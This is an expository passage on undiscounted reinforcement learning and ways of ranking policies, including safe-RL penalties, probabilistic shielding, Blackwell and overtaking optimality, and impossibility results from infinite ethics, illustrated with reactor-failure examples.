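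If the timing of a failure makes no difference, the tie between the two plants is correct. The rewards should include the value of the extra electricity that the second plant produces. If each step of running is worth 0.0001, the first plant scores about −1 + 0.01 = −0.99 and the second about −1 + 100 = 99. These totals are finite because both plants have a finite average life. A known end date would also break the tie, because over forty years of daily steps the first plant is almost certain to fail, while the second fails with probability 0.0145.

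If the sum also includes electricity, the best policy may no longer be the safest. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, ask how large the penalty for a failure must be to prevent this in shortest path problems where some of the absorbing states are unsafe. Suppose the other rewards lie between 0 and 0.0001 per step and no policy lasts more than 1,000 steps on average. The expected totals of these rewards then differ by at most 0.1 between any two policies. If every other policy's probability of failure is at least 0.05 higher than the safest policy's, a penalty above 0.1/0.05 = 2 always outweighs that difference. With a penalty of 1, an additional 0.05 risk of failure lowers the expected sum by only 0.05, which a 0.1 difference in electricity could outweigh.

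In general, the paper's penalty is the range of the other rewards times D/C, where D is the longest expected time to reach an absorbing state and C is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely. If two policies are equally safe, C is 0 and the formula is undefined. No penalty is needed if the safest policy also earns the most, so the paper's claim that any smaller penalty leads to an unsafe policy can't be true in general. Setting the penalty very high to be certain can slow learning, as larger penalties did in a simulated grid with a pool of lava.

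### Computing the probability of ever failing

An alternative is to keep the two sums separate and maximise output subject to a limit on the probability of failure. Output can then be discounted, but Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki argue in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of failure cannot be discounted.

This probability is hard to calculate accurately. Value iteration starting from 0 gives the probability of failing within one step, then two, then three, so it approaches the true value from below. Consider a plant that must run forever with a 0.000001 chance of failing at each step. Its true probability of failure is 1, but after 1,000 rounds the estimate is only about 0.001. Each further round changes the estimate by only about a millionth, so a programmer might reasonably stop there.

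Interval iteration avoids this mistake by also calculating an upper bound, which starts at 1 and moves down, and stopping only when the two bounds are close. For the plant that must run forever, the upper bound stays at 1, and the gap shows that the lower bound is still far off. The upper bound can also get stuck at the wrong value, as value iteration did at −0.1 for the plant that could wait for free. The program must therefore first find all states from which the operator can avoid failure forever and set their probability to 0.

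A limit on how often an agent may fail can make learning unstable even if the agent knows every probability. Lee and colleagues give an example with four positions in a row: failure, position 1, position 2 and the goal. At position 1, the agent chooses left or right and moves as intended with probability 0.7. From position 2, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to position 1. Each step is penalised, so the agent prefers short runs and has a reason to go left into failure. The probability of failure may be at most 0.85.

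Always going left fails with probability 0.89, and always going right with probability 0.59. Suppose the program is evaluating the policy of always going right. Going left once and right thereafter would fail with probability 0.82, which is within the limit, so the program switches to going left. But it then goes left every time, which raises the failure probability to 0.89, above the limit. The program switches back to going right, going left again appears to be within the limit, and the cycle repeats forever. Lee and colleagues prevent this by calculating failure probabilities over one step, two steps and so on, and permanently excluding an action once its failure probability exceeds the limit at any of these lengths. In the example, the program then settles on always going right.

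### Probabilistic shielding

Going left once and then right would in fact respect the limit, but only an agent with some memory can do this. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, provide the memory by adding a number to the state, which is the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. Their method has three steps:

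1. Use interval iteration to calculate, for every state, an upper bound on the lowest achievable probability of ever failing.
2. Start with an allowance equal to the permitted probability. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for every possible next state. The average of these, weighted by their probabilities, may not exceed the current allowance, and none may be below the bound for its state.
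3. Train the agent with any standard learning algorithm, letting it choose only among actions that satisfy these rules.

In the example with four positions, the initial allowance is 0.85. Going left leads to failure with probability 0.7, where the allowance must be 1, and to position 2 with probability 0.3. The allowance at position 2 can be 0.5, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 and the lowest achievable probability of failure from there is about 0.41. If the agent then returns to position 1, its allowance is at most 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71. Going left again would require at least 0.82, so the agent can no longer choose left with certainty.

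The guarantee follows from the rules for allowances. The allowance never increases on average, so its expected value at any later step is at most the permitted probability p. Since the allowance is 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of having reached one by that step is also at most p. This is true at every step, so it is also true over an unlimited future. It applies to every policy the agent might try, including poor ones early in training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, if some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires, the agent's best score approaches the best score of any policy within the limit as the upper bounds become more accurate.

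The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with permitted failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest task was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states, even with the positions of the coins left out. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on all six tasks. On the four tasks that involved crossing a grid while avoiding bombs or lava, it earned almost the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, and much more slowly on the two bridge-crossing tasks, where the direct route was too dangerous. Two established methods that learn by trial and error also appeared to learn to respect the limit, but neither earned a good reward on every task.

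The simulated episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so only the proof supports the claim of safety over an unlimited future. The proof requires the original model to have finitely many states and correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. If a reactor's true hazard is ten times the modelled one, the shield will permit policies that exceed the limit.

The additional memory is necessary because the reward is discounted and the failure probability is not. If both were undiscounted sums in an absorbing model, memory would be unnecessary. For any policy in such a model, some stationary policy, possibly randomized, uses each action in each state the same expected number of times. The stationary policy therefore has the same expected reward and number of failures.

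### Rewriting a total as a discounted sum

Some undiscounted problems can be converted into discounted ones and solved with the same methods. In a paper first circulated in 2015, Eugene Feinberg and Jefferson Huang give conditions for this, mainly that the expected remaining lifetime has a finite upper limit across all policies and starting states. Let m(s) be the longest expected remaining lifetime from state s under any policy, and let K be the largest of these. The discounted problem has the discount factor 1 − 1/K. The conversion divides each reward in state s by m(s). It multiplies each probability of moving from s to a non-absorbing state s′ by m(s′)/m(s), then divides by the discount factor. Any remaining probability goes to the absorbing state. Multiplying the discounted value of s by m(s) gives the original undiscounted value.

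For the plant with the maintenance step, the longest expected lifetime is 1,000 steps both before and after maintenance, so the discount factor is 0.999. The probability of surviving a step of maintenance changes from 0.999 to 0.999/0.999 = 1. Maintenance followed by shutdown has a discounted loss of

0.001/1,000 + 0.999 × 0.005/1,000 = 0.000005995,

and multiplying this by 1,000 gives 0.005995, as before. The late failure has not lost any weight, because the discount factor replaces the chance that the plant would already have stopped.

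The usual results for discounted problems then apply, including a unique bounded solution of the Bellman equation and, with finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy. If the operator can keep the plant waiting forever without risk, there is no upper limit on its lifetime and the method doesn't apply. The calculation can be slow when the limit is finite but large. If the longest expected lifetime is a million steps, the discount factor is 0.999999, and value iteration needs about 6.9 million rounds to guarantee that it cuts the error by a factor of 1,000.

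## Ranking policies whose totals diverge

Suppose a plant returns to service after every failure and always has some chance of failing again. Every policy's undiscounted sum may then be minus infinity, but some policies can still be better than others. For example, an old plant might fail with probability 0.02 at each step. The operator can overhaul it, with a 0.5 probability of failure during the overhaul and 0.01 at every step afterwards. Compared with never overhauling, an immediate overhaul adds 0.48 expected failures at step 0 and prevents 0.01 at each later step. After 49 steps both policies have the same expected number of failures, and from then on the overhauled plant has fewer. We can rank such policies by comparing how their failures accumulate instead of their final totals.

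### Failure frequency

The simplest method compares policies by their long-run average reward, which for the reactor is minus the failure frequency. This average is −0.02 for the old plant and −0.01 for the overhauled one, so the method favours the overhaul.

Nuclear engineers also state risk as a rate. Core damage frequency is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel in the core. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average. However, core damage frequency describes a plant's risk in its present condition, whereas the long-run average is a limit over an infinite future, so the risk in any single year doesn't affect it.

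As a result, a plant that fails at each of its first thousand steps and then never fails again has the same long-run average as a plant that never fails. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as the major problem with averaging, because everything that happens before a system settles down becomes irrelevant. In the overhaul example, waiting a thousand steps before overhauling the plant would cause ten more expected failures than overhauling it immediately, but the long-run failure frequency would still be 0.01.

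The failure frequency can also jump when a policy changes slightly. An operator who overhauls the old plant with probability 0.000001 at each step is certain to overhaul it eventually, so the frequency is 0.01. If that probability is 0, the overhaul never happens and the frequency is 0.02. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) that such jumps can make learning inefficient for programs that improve a policy by small adjustments.

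Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, claims that reordering the rewards never changes their long-run average. This is true if only finitely many rewards move, but moving infinitely many can change the average. For example, the rewards of a plant that fails at every second step can be reordered into those of a plant that fails at every tenth.

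### Comparing running totals

Let u and v be the streams of expected rewards under two policies. The lead of u over v after step T is

D(T) = (u₀ − v₀) + (u₁ − v₁) + … + (u_T − v_T).

The lead can stay finite even when both totals go to minus infinity. Four rules use it, or a discounted version of it, to decide whether u is at least as good as v:

- Overtaking: lim inf D(T) ≥ 0 as T grows.
- Average overtaking: lim inf [D(0) + D(1) + … + D(T)]/(T + 1) ≥ 0 as T grows.
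- 0-discount optimality: lim inf Σ γᵗ(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1 from below.
- Blackwell optimality: Σ γᵗ(uₜ − vₜ) ≥ 0 for every γ close enough to 1.

The limit inferior (lim inf) is roughly the lowest level that a quantity keeps returning to. A policy is optimal under one of these rules if, from every starting state, its stream is at least as good as every other policy's. Blackwell optimality also requires the same range of γ to work against all the other policies.

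Suppose one plant fails at every even step (0, 2, 4, …) and another at every odd step (1, 3, 5, …). Both have a failure frequency of 0.5. The lead of the odd plant is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so it is never behind and keeps moving one failure ahead. Overtaking therefore ranks it higher. Its average lead is 1/2, and its discounted lead is

1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + … = 1/(1 + γ),

which also tends to 1/2 as γ approaches 1. By both measures the odd plant is better by half a failure.

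If both plants will close at some distant date, and the number of steps until then is equally likely to be odd or even, the odd plant will have 0.5 fewer failures on average. If γ is instead the probability that both plants stay open after each step, the discounted lead is the expected difference in failures before they close. The limit is the value this difference approaches as closure at any given step becomes very unlikely.

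*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, an essay on comparing the welfare of infinitely many generations, calls the 0-discount rule limit-discounted utilitarianism. For any fixed γ, discounting makes everything after some date negligible, as one reader objected, but that date moves further away without limit as γ approaches 1. The immediate overhaul's discounted lead over leaving the plant alone, −0.48 + 0.01γ/(1 − γ), also grows without limit, although all the benefits come later. Another reader pointed out that the results depend on the order of the rewards, which is less of a problem for the steps of a reactor than for a collection of people with no natural order.

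### Two stations that separate the rules

Consider two power stations with two reactors each, where every reactor returns to service one step after a failure. At station A, both reactors fail at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. At station B, one reactor fails at step 0, and both fail at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. The reward streams are

A: 0, −2, 0, −2, 0, …
B: −1, 0, −2, 0, −2, …

The step-by-step differences are 1, −2, 2, −2, …, so A's lead is 1, −1, 1, −1, …. Overtaking cannot compare the stations, because each keeps falling behind the other. The average lead is 0, so average overtaking makes them equally good. The discounted lead of A is

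1 − 2γ + 2γ² − 2γ³ + … = 1 − 2γ/(1 + γ) = (1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

This difference tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, so the stations are also equally good under the 0-discount rule. But it is positive for every γ below 1 (about 0.005 at γ = 0.99), so the Blackwell rule ranks station A higher.

The Blackwell rule also keeps a small time preference in simpler cases. It ranks a failure at step 10,000 above one at step 0 because the later failure has a smaller discounted loss for every γ below 1, even though the difference tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The 0-discount rule takes the limit of this difference, so it ranks the two failures as equally bad.

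| Comparison | Long-run average | Overtaking | Average overtaking and 0-discount | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures or 1,000 early failures | Equal | No failures | No failures | No failures |
| Odd plant or even plant | Equal | Odd plant | Odd plant | Odd plant |
| Station A or station B | Equal | No ranking | Equal | Station A |
| One failure at step 0 or at step 10,000 | Equal | Equal | Equal | Step 10,000 |

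Arthur Veinott placed these rules in a series in the 1960s. A policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every other policy π and every starting state,

lim inf (1 − γ)⁻ⁿ [V(π*) − V(π)] ≥ 0 as γ approaches 1,

where V is the discounted score and n can be −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. With n = −1 the formula compares long-run averages, and with n = 0 it is the 0-discount rule. Larger values of n magnify smaller differences. With n = 1, the discounted lead of station A becomes 1/(1 + γ), which tends to 1/2 instead of 0. In a finite MDP, a policy is Blackwell optimal exactly when it is n-discount optimal for every n. A Blackwell optimal policy is therefore also 0-discount optimal, and the remaining time preference only breaks ties.

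In a finite MDP, the discounted score of a stationary policy is its long-run average divided by 1 − γ, plus a constant called the bias, plus terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. For an immediate overhaul, the score is −0.01/(1 − γ) − 0.49, where the bias is −0.49 because the overhaul has 0.49 more expected failures than an ordinary step of the overhauled plant. If the overhaul waits a thousand steps, the constant is −10.49 in the limit. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* recommends subtracting the long-run average from each step before summing, which keeps the sum bounded. The 0-discount rule compares long-run averages first and uses the bias only if they are equal.

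*Sensitive optimality criteria in countable state dynamic programming* (Hordijk and Sladky, 1975) gives the same series of rules without discounting. The first rule averages the rewards, the second averages the running totals, the third averages the running totals of those totals, and so on. The paper proves that each rule has the same optimal policies as the corresponding discounted rule, even with infinitely many states. The proof requires, among other conditions, one state to which the process keeps returning quickly enough under every stationary policy. Without such conditions, a 0-discount optimal policy need not be optimal under average overtaking.

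### Blackwell's existence theorem

David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy, which can be stationary and deterministic. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a standard proof:

1. For a fixed stationary policy, the Bellman equation is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state. Its solution is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
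2. The difference between two policies' values is therefore also a ratio of polynomials. Either it is zero for every γ, or it is zero for only finitely many.
3. There are finitely many stationary deterministic policies and finitely many states, so there are finitely many values of γ at which any two policies change places. Above the largest of these, the order never changes, and a policy that is optimal there remains optimal all the way to 1.

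*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal stationary policy. Blackwell's theorem concerns the last segment, the one closest to 1.

In the overhaul example, the ranking of the two policies reverses at γ = 48/49, or about 0.98, and overhauling immediately is optimal for any higher discount factor. The exact value of γ doesn't matter within this last segment, so nobody has to justify choosing 0.99 over 0.999 as a measure of how much the future counts.

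As with the unrepaired fault, no single discount factor is high enough for all plants. If the overhaul prevents s expected failures at each later step, the ranking of the two policies reverses at γ = 0.48/(0.48 + s), which approaches 1 as s approaches 0. An infinite collection of problems may therefore have no common threshold, but a finite collection has one, the largest of the individual thresholds. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this fact about finite collections.

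The theorem also requires known transition probabilities. A robust MDP instead specifies a range of probabilities, and a policy's value is its worst case over that range. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) constructs a robust MDP in which two policies swap rank infinitely often as γ approaches 1, so there is no last segment and no Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that one exists if the uncertainty is separate for each state-action pair and the range of probabilities has finitely many corners.

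### How close to 1 is close enough

Solving a discounted problem with γ above the threshold gives a Blackwell optimal policy, but that policy can be optimal from a lower γ onward. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with one choice among three actions. Action 1 earns 1 immediately. Action 2 earns 0, 6 and −8 at successive steps, and action 3 earns 0, 8/3 and −16/9. The undiscounted totals are 1, −2 and 8/9, so action 1 is the only Blackwell optimal choice.

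Action 2 is best when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, and action 1 is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards. But action 3 ties with action 1 at γ = 3/4, so a program using that discount factor might choose action 3. The threshold above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal is therefore 3/4. In longer examples, the better of two policies can switch any number of times as γ rises, at any chosen values of γ.

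Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a discount factor that is high enough for any MDP with a given number of states and given limits on the size and precision of its rewards and probabilities. The threshold and 1 are both roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and two different roots of such a polynomial cannot be arbitrarily close. For the overhaul example, with two states and all numbers in hundredths, their formula gives a discount factor of about 1 − 3 × 10⁻³⁷, while the true threshold is 0.98.

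Value iteration would be impractically slow with such a discount factor, but linear programming can still solve the problem in polynomial time because the number of digits in γ grows only moderately with the size of the model.

Better mathematics can narrow this gap but not remove it. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the bounds and constructs cases in which the threshold itself is extremely close to 1. If the transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M, a chain of unlikely transitions can shrink the distance from the threshold to 1 by a factor of about M for each additional state. Even without randomness, an MDP with d + 1 states can have a threshold equal to the largest root between 0 and 1 of a polynomial of degree d.

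Even a discount factor above the threshold may not be enough in practice. In an example from Denis, an agent can either earn a small reward at every step or travel to a distant place where each step earns more. If the small reward is 0.01, the large one is 1 and the journey takes a thousand steps, the threshold is about 0.9954. Just above it, the two policies have almost the same discounted score, so an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal policy may still choose to stay and earn 0.01 per step forever instead of 1.

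### When no policy overtakes the others

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that every finite MDP has a 0-discount optimal policy, but an overtaking optimal policy may not exist. The two stations show this if we treat them as two choices facing one operator. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022) gives an equivalent example, based on one from 1968 by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller. If choosing B causes x expected failures at step 0 instead of one, A's lead alternates between x and x − 2, so neither choice overtakes the other when x is between 0 and 2. Average overtaking favours A if x is greater than 1 and B if x is less than 1.

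Even without the alternation between odd and even steps, there may be no overtaking optimal policy. In 1965, Barry Brown constructed an aperiodic MDP, one without a fixed cycle, in which no policy is overtaking optimal, though there is still a best policy among the stationary ones. *A counterexample on overtaking optimality* (Nowak and Vega-Amaya, 1999) gives an aperiodic example in which no policy is overtaking optimal even among the stationary ones, although the process settles down exponentially fast.

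A weaker version of overtaking avoids some of these failures. Flesch, Predtetchinski and Solan (2017), in *Sporadic Overtaking Optimality in Markov Decision Problems*, call a policy sporadic overtaking optimal if no other policy is strictly ahead at every sufficiently late step. Both stations pass this test when x is between 0 and 2. Flesch et al. prove that if transitions are not random, a stationary policy of this kind always exists, and every Blackwell optimal policy is one. With random transitions, there may be none.

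The weaker test can also accept a worse policy. Suppose one plant never runs, with rewards 0, 0, 0, …, and another alternates between producing electricity and failing, with rewards 1, −1, 1, −1, …. The alternating plant's lead in total reward is 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The idle plant passes the test because the totals are equal at every second step. Average overtaking and the 0-discount rule both rank the alternating plant higher by 1/2.

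Under some definitions of overtaking, including the one in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019), a lead that shrinks to zero can still decide the ranking. Such a lead does not count under Jonsson's definition, which uses the limit inferior. In an example of the same form as the 2019 paper's, a steady shutdown procedure succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step, while a quick procedure succeeds with probability 0.5 at the first step and 0.1 at each later step. Both are certain to succeed eventually, the steady one after an average of 9.1 steps and the quick one after an average of 6.

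From 53 steps onwards, the steady procedure has the higher chance of having succeeded, so it overtakes the quick one. But by then each has only about a 0.2% chance of being unfinished. The quick procedure scores higher under every discount factor γ, so discounting would never select the overtaking optimal policy. The two procedures are equally good for an operator who cares only whether the shutdown eventually succeeds.

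### Jonsson's axioms

Average overtaking and the 0-discount rule agree on all streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs. Jonsson asks whether another reasonable rule could also do without discounting and still always provide an optimal policy. He considers rankings of expected reward streams that satisfy five axioms:

- Monotonicity: a stream that is better at some step and worse at none is better.
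- Equal treatment of steps: swapping the rewards at two steps leaves a stream equally good.
- Consistency with finite periods: if u is better than v whenever we replace all rewards after step n with 0, for every large enough n, then u is at least as good as v.
- Stationarity: putting the same reward in front of two streams does not change their order.
- Invariance: adding the same stream to both does not change their order.

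The long-run average violates monotonicity because a single failure does not change it. The Blackwell rule violates equal treatment because it ranks a later failure as better than an earlier one. Overtaking, average overtaking and the 0-discount rule satisfy all five axioms.

The axioms restrict how we can compare the two stations. Station B's stream is station A's stream delayed by one step, with x expected failures in front. Suppose B is at least as good as A. By stationarity, delaying both streams by a step and putting x failures in front of each keeps their order. A stream with x failures at each of the first two steps, followed by A's stream, is therefore at least as good as A's stream. A's stream has two failures in its first two steps and then repeats. Equal treatment and invariance let us move failures between those two steps, so 2x can be at most 2, and x at most 1. The same argument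 in the other direction shows that A can be at least as good as B only if x is at least 1. A ranking that satisfies the axioms must therefore either agree with average overtaking about the stations or fail to rank them.

Jonsson extends this to all streams from stationary policies in finite MDPs. If a stationary policy is optimal among all stationary policies under a ranking that satisfies the five axioms, it is also optimal under average overtaking. If such a ranking also satisfies a continuity condition and can compare any two of these streams, it ranks them exactly as average overtaking does, and an optimal stationary policy exists.

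A second theorem assumes only monotonicity, invariance and a compensation principle. Under this principle, delaying a stream by one step leaves it equally good if the gap is filled with a reward equal to the stream's long-run average. Station A averages −1 per step, so delaying its stream by one step and filling the gap with a failure makes no difference.

The proof is short when u and v have the same long-run average. Let D be the stream of leads D(0), D(1), D(2), …, and let (0, D) be the same stream delayed one step, with a 0 in front. Subtracting (0, D) from D gives u − v, so by invariance u is at least as good as v exactly when D is at least as good as (0, D). By compensation, D is as good as (d, D), where d is the average lead. By monotonicity, (d, D) is at least as good as (0, D) exactly when d is at least 0. So u is at least as good as v exactly when the average lead is at least 0,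 which is the average overtaking rule.

For the odd and even plants, D is 1, 0, 1, 0, … and d is 1/2. Anyone who calls the two plants equally good must reject at least one of monotonicity, invariance and compensation. Compensation is the least obvious, since it assumes that a one-step delay is worth exactly one average step.

The theorems compare expected rewards, so they do not apply to a risk-averse operator. Jonsson leaves open whether the five-axiom theorem holds when policies may depend on time. He requires comparability only between streams from stationary policies, because impossibility theorems show that no explicit ranking of all streams can satisfy both monotonicity and equal treatment.

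### Diffuse charges

Another approach is to average rewards over an infinite future with weights that add up to 1, but give each step a weight of 0. This is impossible with ordinary weights, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0. Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, use diffuse charges instead. A charge assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to every set of steps, and the weights need to add up only when we combine finitely many sets that don't overlap. It is diffuse if each step has weight 0.

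For example, a diffuse charge can give a weight of 1/2 to the set of odd steps, 1/2 to the set of even steps and 1/10 to the set containing every tenth step. A plant that fails at every tenth step scores −1/10. The score equals the long-run average whenever that average exists, and it is also defined for a stream whose failure rate does not converge.

A diffuse charge need not follow frequencies. It can place all its weight on the even steps, all of it on the multiples of 4, and so on for every power of 2. This is consistent because no single step belongs to all of these sets. Under such a charge, a plant that fails only at every 1,024th step scores −1, the same as one that fails at every even step.

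Abraham Neyman excluded such charges in 2023 with a condition called the time value of money principle. It requires that if one stream's running total is at least as high as another's at every step, its score must be at least as high too. For diffuse charges, this means the weight of any set of time steps lies between the lower and upper limits of the fraction of steps so far that are in the set. Neyman proved that in a finite MDP, any Blackwell optimal stationary policy is optimal for every diffuse charge that meets this condition.

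Without Neyman's condition, there may be no optimal policy. Flesch and colleagues prove this with an example, restated here for a plant that must fail exactly once in every pair of steps (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). The operator chooses at which step of each pair the plant fails. The charge spreads half its weight evenly over the odd steps and puts the other half on the even steps, concentrated on the multiples of every power of 2 as before.

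Failing at every even step scores −1/2. The operator can do better by failing at the odd step just before each multiple of 1,024, and at the even step in all other pairs. This avoids the whole penalty for even steps and adds a penalty of only 1/1,024 for odd ones. Using 2,048 instead of 1,024 halves the penalty, and each further doubling halves it again. The score can come as close to 0 as desired, but no policy reaches 0, not even a randomized one.

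For the reactor, diffuse charges meet the requirement of equal weights only by giving every step zero weight. A failure at step 10,000 is as bad as one at step 1 because neither affects the score, and a thousand early failures don't affect it either. In the single-failure version, every policy scores 0. Diffuse charges are suitable only if the aim is a low failure frequency and any finite number of failures is acceptable.

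Giving individual steps some weight as well brings back discounting and can leave no best policy. Flesch and colleagues combine a discounted sum and a diffuse charge in equal parts. In a reactor version of their example, a station has 0.5 expected failures per step until an overhaul, 1.5 during the overhaul and none afterwards. The discounted part weights successive steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Overhauling at the first step scores −0.375. Each further delay raises the score towards −0.25, because the discounted part gives a later overhaul less weight and a finite delay doesn't affect the diffuse part. Never overhauling gives the worst score, −0.5, so there is no best date, as with the shutdown that improved with preparation.

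## How far infinitely many time steps can be treated equally

Under overtaking, average overtaking and the 0-discount rule, swapping the rewards at two steps doesn't make a stream better or worse. Repeated swaps can rearrange any finite number of steps, so those rearrangements make no difference either. But even if a failure is equally bad at any time, no rule can treat all rearrangements of infinitely many steps as equally good and still count every prevented failure as an improvement.

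### Every second step or every fourth

Suppose plant A fails at steps 0, 2, 4, 6, … and plant B at steps 0, 4, 8, 12, …. We can rearrange A's stream into B's by moving the failure at each step 2k to step 4k, so the failure at step 2 moves to step 4 and the failure at step 4 moves to step 8. A's steps without a failure (1, 3, 5, 7, …) move in order to the remaining places (1, 2, 3, 5, …). Each place in B's stream then receives exactly one step from A's.

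If rearranging makes no difference, the two plants are equally good. But B does better than A at steps 2, 6, 10, … and worse at none, so B is better by the Pareto principle (Jonsson's monotonicity axiom). The same conflict arises if B avoids only one of A's failures, because the infinitely many failures that remain can still be rearranged to fill all of A's failure steps.

Economists study this conflict by treating each step as a generation and each reward as that generation's well-being. They usually keep the Pareto principle and require only finite anonymity, under which rearranging finitely many steps leaves a stream equally good. These two principles are compatible because a finite rearrangement changes the running total only temporarily, while preventing a failure raises it permanently.

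Some infinite rearrangements are also compatible with Pareto. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes fixed-step rearrangements, which move steps only within consecutive blocks of some fixed length. With blocks of two, we can swap steps 0 and 1, steps 2 and 3, and so on, which turns failures at every even step into failures at every odd step.

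However, this swap conflicts with Jonsson's stationarity axiom. If failing at steps 0, 2, 4, … is as good as failing at steps 1, 3, 5, …, then by stationarity the two streams remain equally good when we put an uneventful step in front of both, so failing at steps 1, 3, 5, … is as good as failing at steps 2, 4, 6, …. Failing at steps 0, 2, 4, … would then be as good as failing at steps 2, 4, 6, …, which Pareto rules out.

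### How continuity leads to impatience

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, assumes that every stream has a real-valued score and makes five assumptions about it, which HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* also sets out:

- Continuity: a slight change to a stream changes its score only slightly.
- Sensitivity: what happens at the first step can affect the score.
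- Non-complementarity: which of two first steps is better does not depend on what follows, and which of two futures is better does not depend on the first step.
- Stationarity: putting the same first step in front of two streams does not change their order.
- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst stream.

Koopmans proves that these assumptions imply impatience, at least for "certain broad classes of programs".

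A shorter argument, which uses Pareto instead of sensitivity, gives the same result for the reactor if losses can take any value from 0 to 1. A loss of c at every step is better than a single failure at step 0 if c is 0, and worse if c is 1. By continuity, the two are equally good for some c in between.

Putting a step with loss c in front of both streams leaves the constant stream unchanged, and by stationarity the two streams are still equally good. A loss of c followed by a failure is therefore as good as an immediate failure. By Pareto, a step without loss followed by a failure is better than both. This makes a failure at step 1 less bad than one at step 0, which contradicts finite anonymity.

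With a discount factor of 0.99, the matching constant loss is c = 0.01, since 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. Without discounting, no value of c matches, because none gives a total score of −1. The total is 0 if c = 0 and minus infinity if c is any larger.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) examines two ways of measuring how close streams are. Under one, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial period. A stream with a single failure at step n then approaches the failure-free stream as n grows. All these single failures are equally bad by finite anonymity, so a continuous ranking cannot place the failure-free stream above the streams with one failure, which again contradicts Pareto.

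The other measure of distance is the largest difference at any single step. With it, a failure at step 10,000 is as far from no failure as one at step 0, so continuity no longer makes late failures negligible by definition. Diamond's theorem still rules out any complete, transitive and continuous ranking that satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto. Unlike the argument above, it does not assume stationarity.

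This second result needs graded rewards. If the reward at each step records only whether there was a failure, any two different streams are a full unit apart, so every ranking counts as continuous and the theorem rules out no rankings. Someone who records only failures might therefore hope to avoid this result.

### No real-valued score

Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no function from streams to real numbers, continuous or not, satisfies both finite anonymity and Pareto. This holds even if each step can only be "failure" or "no failure".

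The proof begins by listing all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₀, q₁, q₂, … and assigning qₜ to step t. For every real number r between 0 and 1, plant r fails at exactly those steps t where qₜ is at least r. Each plant has a twin with the same stream except that the first failure is missing. Suppose every stream has a real-valued score.

1. By Pareto, the twin of plant r scores higher than plant r, so there is a gap between their scores.
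2. If s is greater than r, plant s avoids infinitely many of plant r's failures, namely those at steps where qₜ is at least r but less than s. The twin of plant r avoids only one. By swapping two steps if necessary, we can make that one a failure that plant s also avoids. Plant s is then better than the twin at infinitely many steps and worse at none, so it scores higher.
3. The gap for plant s therefore lies entirely above the gap for plant r. There is a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1, and each gap contains a fraction. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers than fractions.

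Diamond's second result follows from this theorem because, with graded losses and a continuous ranking, every stream is as good as some constant loss c, and −c would be a real-valued score. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, extend Basu and Mitra's theorem to overtaking and prove that no real-valued score can preserve the overtaking ranking, however one measures closeness between streams.

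The theorem means that no single formula for giving each policy a number can work for all streams. This is less of an obstacle for a particular plant, because a finite MDP has only finitely many stationary deterministic policies. An operator can rank them by average overtaking and number them from worst to best. However, these numbers show only the order, not how much better one policy is than another, and they may have to change when a new policy is added.

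### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Streams can also be ranked without assigning them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there is a complete and transitive ranking of all streams that satisfies finite anonymity and Pareto. He started with a partial ranking, in which one stream is better than another if rearranging finitely many of its steps can make it better in the Pareto sense. This leaves many pairs unranked, such as failing at every even step and failing at every odd step. By Szpilrajn's extension lemma, some complete ranking agrees with every comparison in the partial one.

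The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, the assumption that we can pick one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for picking. The lemma guarantees that a complete ranking exists but does not determine which of the even and odd plants ranks higher. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such ranking has an explicit description.

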